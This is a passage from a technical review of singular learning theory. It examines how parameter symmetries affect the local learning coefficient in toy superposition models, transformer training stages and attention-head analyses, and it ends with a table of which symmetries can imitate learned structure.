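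Only the multiplicity differs. A product of j parameters with a target of zero has multiplicity j at its most degenerate point, and any product with a non-zero target has multiplicity 1. If the only non-zero coefficient is the product of five parameters, the total multiplicity is 7. If it is the single parameter, the total is 11. With a million data points, this difference makes the second polynomial's free energy about 10.5 lower than the first's. The way the model assigns parameters to coefficients determines which polynomial has the lower free energy, so a weaker version of Skalse's point still holds.

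The example also separates the two kinds of symmetry. Its always-present rescalings have dimension 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the offset is 5 and the ceiling on the LLC is 5/2. Every polynomial reaches this ceiling, so the remainder is always zero. Another reply to Skalse made a similar point, calling the model's symmetries "global" and the more interesting ones in neural networks "local". It suggested measuring a learning coefficient relative to the maximum for its model class. When that maximum equals the ceiling, the coefficient's shortfall from it is the remainder ρ.

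Skalse answered that the link between local symmetries and simple functions depends on how a model turns parameters into functions, so the theory still needs an extra assumption. Skalse still expected low learning coefficients to go with simplicity in neural networks. Murfet agreed that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well. Murfet described the learning coefficient as a measure of how much it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a given model, and said that a function has a learning coefficient only relative to a model.

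The disagreement was about ranking functions by simplicity and explaining generalisation. Both sides thought singular learning theory might help explain sudden changes during training, which is closer to how researchers now use the LLC. Even so, a fall in the LLC does not by itself show that a network has learned a simpler function.

### Other causes of a change in the remainder

Grigsby and colleagues found parameter-dependent symmetries in untrained ReLU networks, so these symmetries can exist before a network has learned anything. A rise in the LLC early in training could therefore come from the network losing such accidental symmetries. Comparing a trained network with its own starting point would not remove this effect, because training can destroy the symmetries of the starting weights.

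Regularisation can also create these symmetries. If the LLC falls when weight decay increases, the network may have lost units that could still help with the task.

The LLC can also change while the function stays the same. In the width-3 linear network, for example, it differs between minima that compute the zero function. Whether this counts as a change of structure depends on how structure is defined, because the ranks of the layers differ but no test of the network's outputs could detect the difference.

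A flat LLC curve is also only weak evidence that nothing changed in the network, since the same linear network can lose a rank without its LLC changing.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a further problem with all exact arguments about symmetries. The theory's guarantees require an exact singularity in the limit of infinite data, and the errors at finite data may be very large in a high-dimensional network. Trained networks usually only come close to parameter-dependent symmetries, so theorems about exact LLCs don't directly apply to estimates made at a practical tolerance, though those estimates can still be informative. Replying to a similar objection from Skalse, Murfet said that only experiments can settle whether the formulas work at realistic amounts of data.

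### Six features in two dimensions

The small network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* allows the most controlled test, because the exact LLCs of several solutions are known. It outputs ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the six columns of W are two-dimensional vectors, one per feature. Each input has one active feature, with a strength between 0 and 1.

Two symmetries are always present. Rotating all the columns together preserves the loss, and so does reordering the columns with their biases. The study removes the rotation by describing each solution by its column lengths, the angles between columns and the biases, and it fixes an order for the columns. The rotation would cancel in a comparison of these solutions anyway.

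In the pentagon solution, the sixth feature's column and bias can vary without affecting the loss because the output for that feature is always zero. This is a parameter-dependent symmetry. In a variant of the pentagon where the bias is 1/12, the feature's average value, the output unit is on, so the column's two entries and the bias all affect the loss.

| Solution | Output for the sixth feature | LLC | Loss |
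|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Always 0 | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with positive bias | Always 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | Depends on the input | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Moving from the pentagon to either of the other solutions raises the LLC by 1.5, but only the hexagon represents the sixth feature. The observed runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moved from the pentagon to its variant with the positive bias, and none jumped to the hexagon. Someone who saw only the LLC curve could conclude that the network had learned to represent a new feature, when it had learned only the feature's average. The change in the LLC reflects learning here, but its size isn't enough to tell what the network learned.

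Independent evidence supports the connection between the LLC and these solutions. Plotting the columns of W shows which polygon a network has formed. The free energy formula predicts that the Bayesian posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points, and sampling showed the switch between 600 and 700. In 400 SGD runs, the loss curves levelled off at the losses of the known solutions, and solutions with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs. Without further tuning, the LLC estimates at the most degenerate solutions were negative, although their order was correct. The network has only 18 parameters, so these results don't guarantee similar accuracy in larger networks.

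### Stages in the training of two transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC in two larger networks. One was a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters, and the other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. They smoothed each LLC curve, placed stage boundaries where it levelled off, and looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internals within each stage.

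| Network | Training steps | Changes they found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions, learns common short sequences |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token (LLC falls) |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model learns from its context |
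| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns from the examples in its input |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Does worse on unusually large inputs, and normalisation weights go to zero (LLC falls) |

Each network also had a final stage in which they found no significant change.

Every comparison here is between checkpoints of the same network, so the effects of the always-present symmetries on the exact LLC cancel. These symmetries can still affect the estimates, because the study needed a strong pull to get stable values during training, and a strong pull makes estimates more sensitive to the scale of the weights. The effects of parameter-dependent symmetries don't cancel, and the regression network shows how they may contribute to the differences.

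Ignoring biases, the final normalisation multiplies each coordinate of the residual stream by a gain g, and the output matrix then multiplies it by a vector v with p entries. The function depends on these p + 1 weights only through the p numbers in gv, so an active coordinate adds p/2 to the LLC. If the best value of gv is zero and the gain is zero, v can vary freely and the coordinate adds only 1/2. A gain that collapses to zero then lowers the LLC by (p − 1)/2, so it has no direct effect when p = 1.

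Weights that write to the collapsed coordinate may also matter less. They don't become entirely free, because the coordinate still enters the standard deviation that the normalisation divides by. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC, but they do not fully explain the fall.

Weight decay or gradient noise can push products such as gv to zero, so the task may not have required the collapse. During these stages, however, the network kept improving on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones. This supports the view that something functional happened, but it doesn't show that the collapsed weights caused it.

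The behavioural measures in the table are useful evidence because they don't depend on the LLC. For the language model, these include the accuracy of its predictions for common short sequences and the effect of removing its positional information. Similar stages appeared with other random seeds. In the regression network, Hessian-based statistics didn't show the same clear boundaries.

The main weakness is that the search for behavioural changes came after the stage boundaries were set. A network that keeps learning will probably show some change in any long enough interval, so finding one in most stages is less surprising than it seems. Repeating the search with arbitrary boundaries would help show how much the LLC contributed. Some changes also crossed the boundaries. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change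 in outputs or attention patterns. Despite the word "drives" in its title, the study leaves establishing a causal connection to future work.

### Attention heads

Wang and colleagues compared the attention heads of the same kind of language model using the refined LLC. The heads' offsets cancel in this comparison if their matrices have full rank, but the effect of lost rank does not. In a head the size of those in GPT-2 small, the scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, whose rank is at most 64. If the data determine this product, Aoyagi's formula gives an LLC of 47,104 for these two matrices at rank 64 and 46,752 at rank 63, so losing one rank lowers the LLC by 352. A head could lose rank because it needs fewer distinct patterns, but Ziyin's transformers lost rank as weight decay rose, so regularisation could produce the same difference between two heads.

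To check their results, Wang and colleagues classified the heads without using the LLC. Some heads consistently attended to the previous token, some to the current token, and some continued repeated sequences. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mostly hurt the prediction of multigrams. These types matched the groups that the refined LLC curves formed over training. The final LLC values alone would not have been enough to group the heads with confidence.

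They also tested predictions from the refined LLC by removing heads. One prediction was that the induction head with the higher value on code would specialise in patterns common in code. The text with the largest losses had more punctuation and special characters when they removed that head than when they removed the other induction head.

Wang and colleagues measured the refined LLC of each head on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. The values for the multigram heads in the first layer began to fall in the third stage of training. The researchers hypothesised that these heads were shifting from predicting simple multigrams to passing information to the second layer.

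They tested this by replacing the first-layer heads' activity with its average, but only where it entered a second-layer head that matches brackets. This raised the loss on nested brackets from about the time they had predicted, but by the end of training it had little effect on simple brackets. By a separate measure, the connection between the two groups of heads also strengthened in the fourth stage. Given this timing, the reorganisation of the heads could explain why the whole model's LLC fell during the third stage, which Hoogland and colleagues left open.

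The removal tests don't rely on counting flat directions, so an accidental symmetry could not easily have produced their results. The tests confirm that several LLC differences reflected real differences in what the heads do. They don't show how often an LLC difference would mislead a researcher, because Wang and colleagues followed up only a few of the differences they measured.

### Which symmetries can imitate structure

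The table assumes that both sides of a comparison have the same architecture, free weights and loss. "Cancels" refers to the exact LLC.

| Symmetry | Does it cancel? | Can it imitate learned structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units, flipping signs | It has no effect on the LLC away from the points it leaves fixed | No |
| Reversing groups of ReLU units | It has no effect on the LLC | No |
| Rescaling ReLU units | Yes | Only through estimation error |
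| Matrix freedom in linear layers and attention heads | Yes, except in models with minima at unusually small orbits | Only through estimation error |
| Scaling before a normalisation layer | Yes | Only through estimation error |
| Unit with zero outgoing weights | No | Yes, if weight decay or gradient noise removed the unit |
| Overlapping units | No | Yes, if the optimiser merged them |
| Unit that is off for all the data | No | Yes, since it also occurs at random weights |
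| Units in neighbouring layers that are never on together | No | Yes, since they also occur at random weights |
| Lost rank in linear layers or attention heads | No | Yes, through weight decay or between two minima with the same function |
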